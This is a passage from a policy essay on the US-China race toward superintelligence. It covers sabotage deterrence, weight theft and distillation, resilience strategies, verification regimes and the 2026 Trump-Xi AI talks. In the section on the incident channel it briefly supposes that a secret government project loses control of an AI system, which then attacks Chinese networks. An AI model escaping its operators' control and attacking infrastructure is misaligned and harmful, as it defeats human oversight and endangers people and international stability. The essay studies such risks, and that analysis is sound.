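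Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, raise a different problem. If a government gives in to the threat, it loses its project, and if it ignores the threat and the rival attacks, it also loses its project. So it might as well try. A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) for when a nuclear first strike would pay can make this more precise. A state should make the attempt if

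πV > I + (1 − π)D,

where V is the value of success, π the chance of success, I the cost of trying and D the extra damage the state suffers if it fails. Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence is worth 100 and the project costs 30. If a rival would only wreck the project, D is zero, and the state should go ahead if it has more than a 30 per cent chance of finishing. If failure would also bring damage worth 70, it would need a chance of about 59 per cent. To deter a determined government, a rival has to make sabotage very likely to succeed or threaten something worse.

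Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a government that refused to stop. That government would have to spend money protecting its project, and refusing inspections would reveal its intentions. This claim is more modest than the original one, that mutual threats could produce a stalemate and postpone superintelligence.

Threatening something worse brings back the risk of war. Wildeford and Delaney note that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance is itself an act of aggression, and that governments will come to see sabotage as self-defence. Even if Chinese leaders believed this, the United States could still retaliate against sabotage.

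Covert sabotage is therefore a much more credible threat than a missile strike on a nuclear power's territory. But it works poorly as a warning, since the victim might think its training run had failed by accident.

### How a takeover would change the target

Hendrycks and colleagues criticise the idea of an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence. They picture a desert compound that would be easy to find by satellite and hit with missiles, and they do not expect China to stand by while the US finishes the project.

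If the US government merged the labs, an attack would also achieve more, because the whole effort would depend on one project. A rival would be less likely to mistake a Pentagon site with no customers for an ordinary commercial data centre, and could more easily justify attacking it under the laws of war, which allow attacks only on military objectives.

Commercial ownership does little to protect data centres in a war. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, although that conflict was unrelated to a race to superintelligence.

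A government project would probably be better at keeping out spies and saboteurs, but this could be dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which generally favours deterrence over racing, warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. A rival would then have to choose between doing nothing and risking a war. It would also know less about its target. It could photograph the buildings and estimate their electricity use, but not tell how capable the newest model was.

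Hendrycks and colleagues think that reaching this level of security would take the United States years of intense effort and drive away foreign researchers, including the Chinese nationals who make up more than a tenth of the research staff at most American AI companies. If they are right, a takeover would make the project an obvious target long before it was secure.

### Stealing instead of building

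A rival might prefer to steal the project's results rather than destroy them. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very probably steal a frontier model's weights if it wanted to, and could use them to keep up even if its own labs fell behind.

The publicly known cases are less dramatic. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. While working with technology companies in China, Ding had taken more than a thousand files, many about the computer systems Google uses to train AI. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and read employees' discussions of the company's technology. The New York Times reported the next year that OpenAI believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

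In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of copying some of Claude's abilities by training their own models on its answers, a technique known as distillation. It said the three companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. This broke Anthropic's terms of service, but it is very different from stealing the model, and Anthropic did not show that the Chinese government had ordered it.

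No foreign state obtained the weights of a frontier model in any of these cases. The cases may understate the problem, because a lab might never notice a successful theft and a government that did notice might not disclose it. They still suggest that a rival can learn a good deal without taking over its own labs.

Stealing a frontier model's weights is cheap compared with building a frontier lab, but a state would still need enough chips to run the model. Without its own researchers and data centres, it couldn't build the next one and would have to keep stealing. The Soviet Union likewise needed an industry to use the bomb design it got from Los Alamos. For a country with little compute, one good stolen model might still be worth more than years of spending on a national one.

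Arnold warns that spying to monitor a rival can easily turn into stealing its secrets to get ahead. The reply under Wildeford and Delaney's article, however, describes theft as a mild form of sabotage that narrows the gap between the two countries and so reduces the reason for a more violent attack. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might consider a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting the leader's work or stealing its models.

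If this is right, poor security at the American labs has had an odd benefit. A takeover that closed the public chatbots would end distillation, and tighter vetting would make a case like Ding's less likely. Foreign governments would then lose their cheapest way of keeping up and have more reason to build a national project, sabotage the American one or negotiate with Washington.

### Preparing to come second

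A rival could also accept that the United States might reach AGI first and try to ensure its own survival. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (RAND, 2026), Frelinger and Mueller attribute the danger of an all-out race to the belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to deter conflict by making its AI industry more resilient. They draw on the Cold War, when missile submarines reassured each side that it could survive a surprise attack, so neither had to strike first in a crisis.

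Frelinger and Mueller's approach, in which protection is a reason not to panic, is nearly the opposite of what Hendrycks and colleagues recommend. They compare protected data centres to missile defences, which could tempt the government that has them to attack because it no longer fears the response. Which view fits depends mainly on what the data centres are for. Protecting them makes everyone calmer if they run a country's hospitals and air defences, but makes a rival more desperate if they are about to produce a weapon that could disarm it.

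Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurances, as an alternative to threats of preventive war. A July 2026 RAND report adds the economic argument that, if AI causes serious accidents that spread through infrastructure and supply chains, a country that loses the initial AI race but recovers better from those accidents could pull ahead later.

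Backup systems and secure networks may be the most practical option for a middle-sized country, since they are useful whoever wins the AI race. They would help little if superintelligence let its first owner overpower everyone else.

### What an agreement would have to verify

Two governments could instead agree to limit their most dangerous AI projects. Each would then need a way to check that the other was keeping to the agreement.

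| What each side would need to know | If several private labs do the work | If one government project does it |
|---|---|---|
| Where the large groups of chips are | Many sites, but sales and electricity records help | Fewer declared sites, but the military could hide others on its bases |
| What the chips are doing | Training and customer service share the same data centres | Little customer traffic to sort through, but the work is secret |
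| Whether AI is doing AI research by itself | Employees publish, talk and change jobs | Only people with security clearances know |
| Whether humans approve attacks | The labs may not know how the military uses their models | The project may know, but the armed forces could change the software later |

The chips are the easiest part to control because they are physical objects that few companies can make. Hendrycks and colleagues would treat them much like enriched uranium, with licences for every sale, visits to data centres and tamper-evident cameras. Software could also let a chip report its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is enough to show what country it is in.

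Inspectors would find it harder to learn what the chips were doing without also learning the other side's secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could examine the code on site and report only whether the project complied with the agreement. They call this speculative, and Arnold objects that the tools may not exist until after the dangerous work is done. Both governments would also have to trust the AI inspector, which would itself be a tempting target for sabotage.

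A single American project would make some of this easier. The president could order it to stop, but might need a new law to halt five private companies. Foreign inspectors would also have fewer places to visit. However, officials would have to ask the defence establishment to admit Chinese inspectors to its most secret laboratory. Private labs are harder to count but less secretive, and a company that wants foreign customers has a commercial reason to show that its products are safe.

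Wildeford and Delaney think mistrust between the United States and China could defeat any agreement to slow down. Hendrycks and Khoja believe the threat of sabotage would help, because governments that fear an attack have a reason to prove they are not provoking one. That fear could lead to inspections, but it could also lead a government to hide its chips better.

### What the US-China talks have produced

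Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. After the first meeting, in Beijing, Fudan University (2026) credited them with bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue. However, *Trump-Xi 2026 Summits* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, found little progress on AI, cyber operations or export controls.

At the September summit in Washington, the US and China went further. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. In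 mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi had both rebuffed calls from within the American technology industry to slow AI down, according to *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026). Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, nevertheless expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported on 11 November.

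Eight days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This sounds broader than the agreement Xi reached with President Biden in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But Bessent also described the new rule as applying to "major" military operations, so it might still allow a drone to choose its own target in a small raid. He mentioned no inspections, and outsiders could hardly check such a promise anyway.

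The two countries were still competing over chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

The two governments have announced no limits on how large a model either country may train or who may own the lab. The incident channel could still be useful after an American takeover. If a secret project lost control of an AI system that then attacked Chinese networks, a quick warning might persuade Beijing that the attack was an accident. But American officials would have to be willing to admit a failure in a classified programme, possibly before telling Congress.

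### An international agency for AI

Some proposals would have an international body do the checking, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested one that would inspect projects above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits and limit how the projects released their models. Belfield's 2024 plan for an allied AI project also included such an agency, which would certify each country's AI rules. A separate agreement would stop countries without certified rules from importing advanced chips.

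The IAEA is a limited model for overseeing military AI. Its main task is to check that countries without nuclear weapons do not secretly make them from civilian material. The five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, choose which of their sites to open to inspectors and keep their weapons laboratories closed. An AI agency with the same exemption could inspect a start-up in Seoul but not a superintelligence project run by the Pentagon.

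The US government has little interest in a stronger agency. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The leading country has the most to lose from inspections, because they might slow it down and inspectors might take its methods home. American officials would also worry that China would sign the agreement and then cheat.

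China has been more welcoming to international bodies, and in July 2025 proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation with headquarters in Shanghai. But it would have good reasons to distrust an agency that could cut off chips. Its labs still depend on American processors, so a limit on compute could keep them permanently behind. Inspectors could also be spies. In 1999 the Washington Post reported that American intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Chinese officials would expect foreign inspectors to spy on DeepSeek's data centres, as the Pentagon would expect Chinese inspectors to spy on its own.
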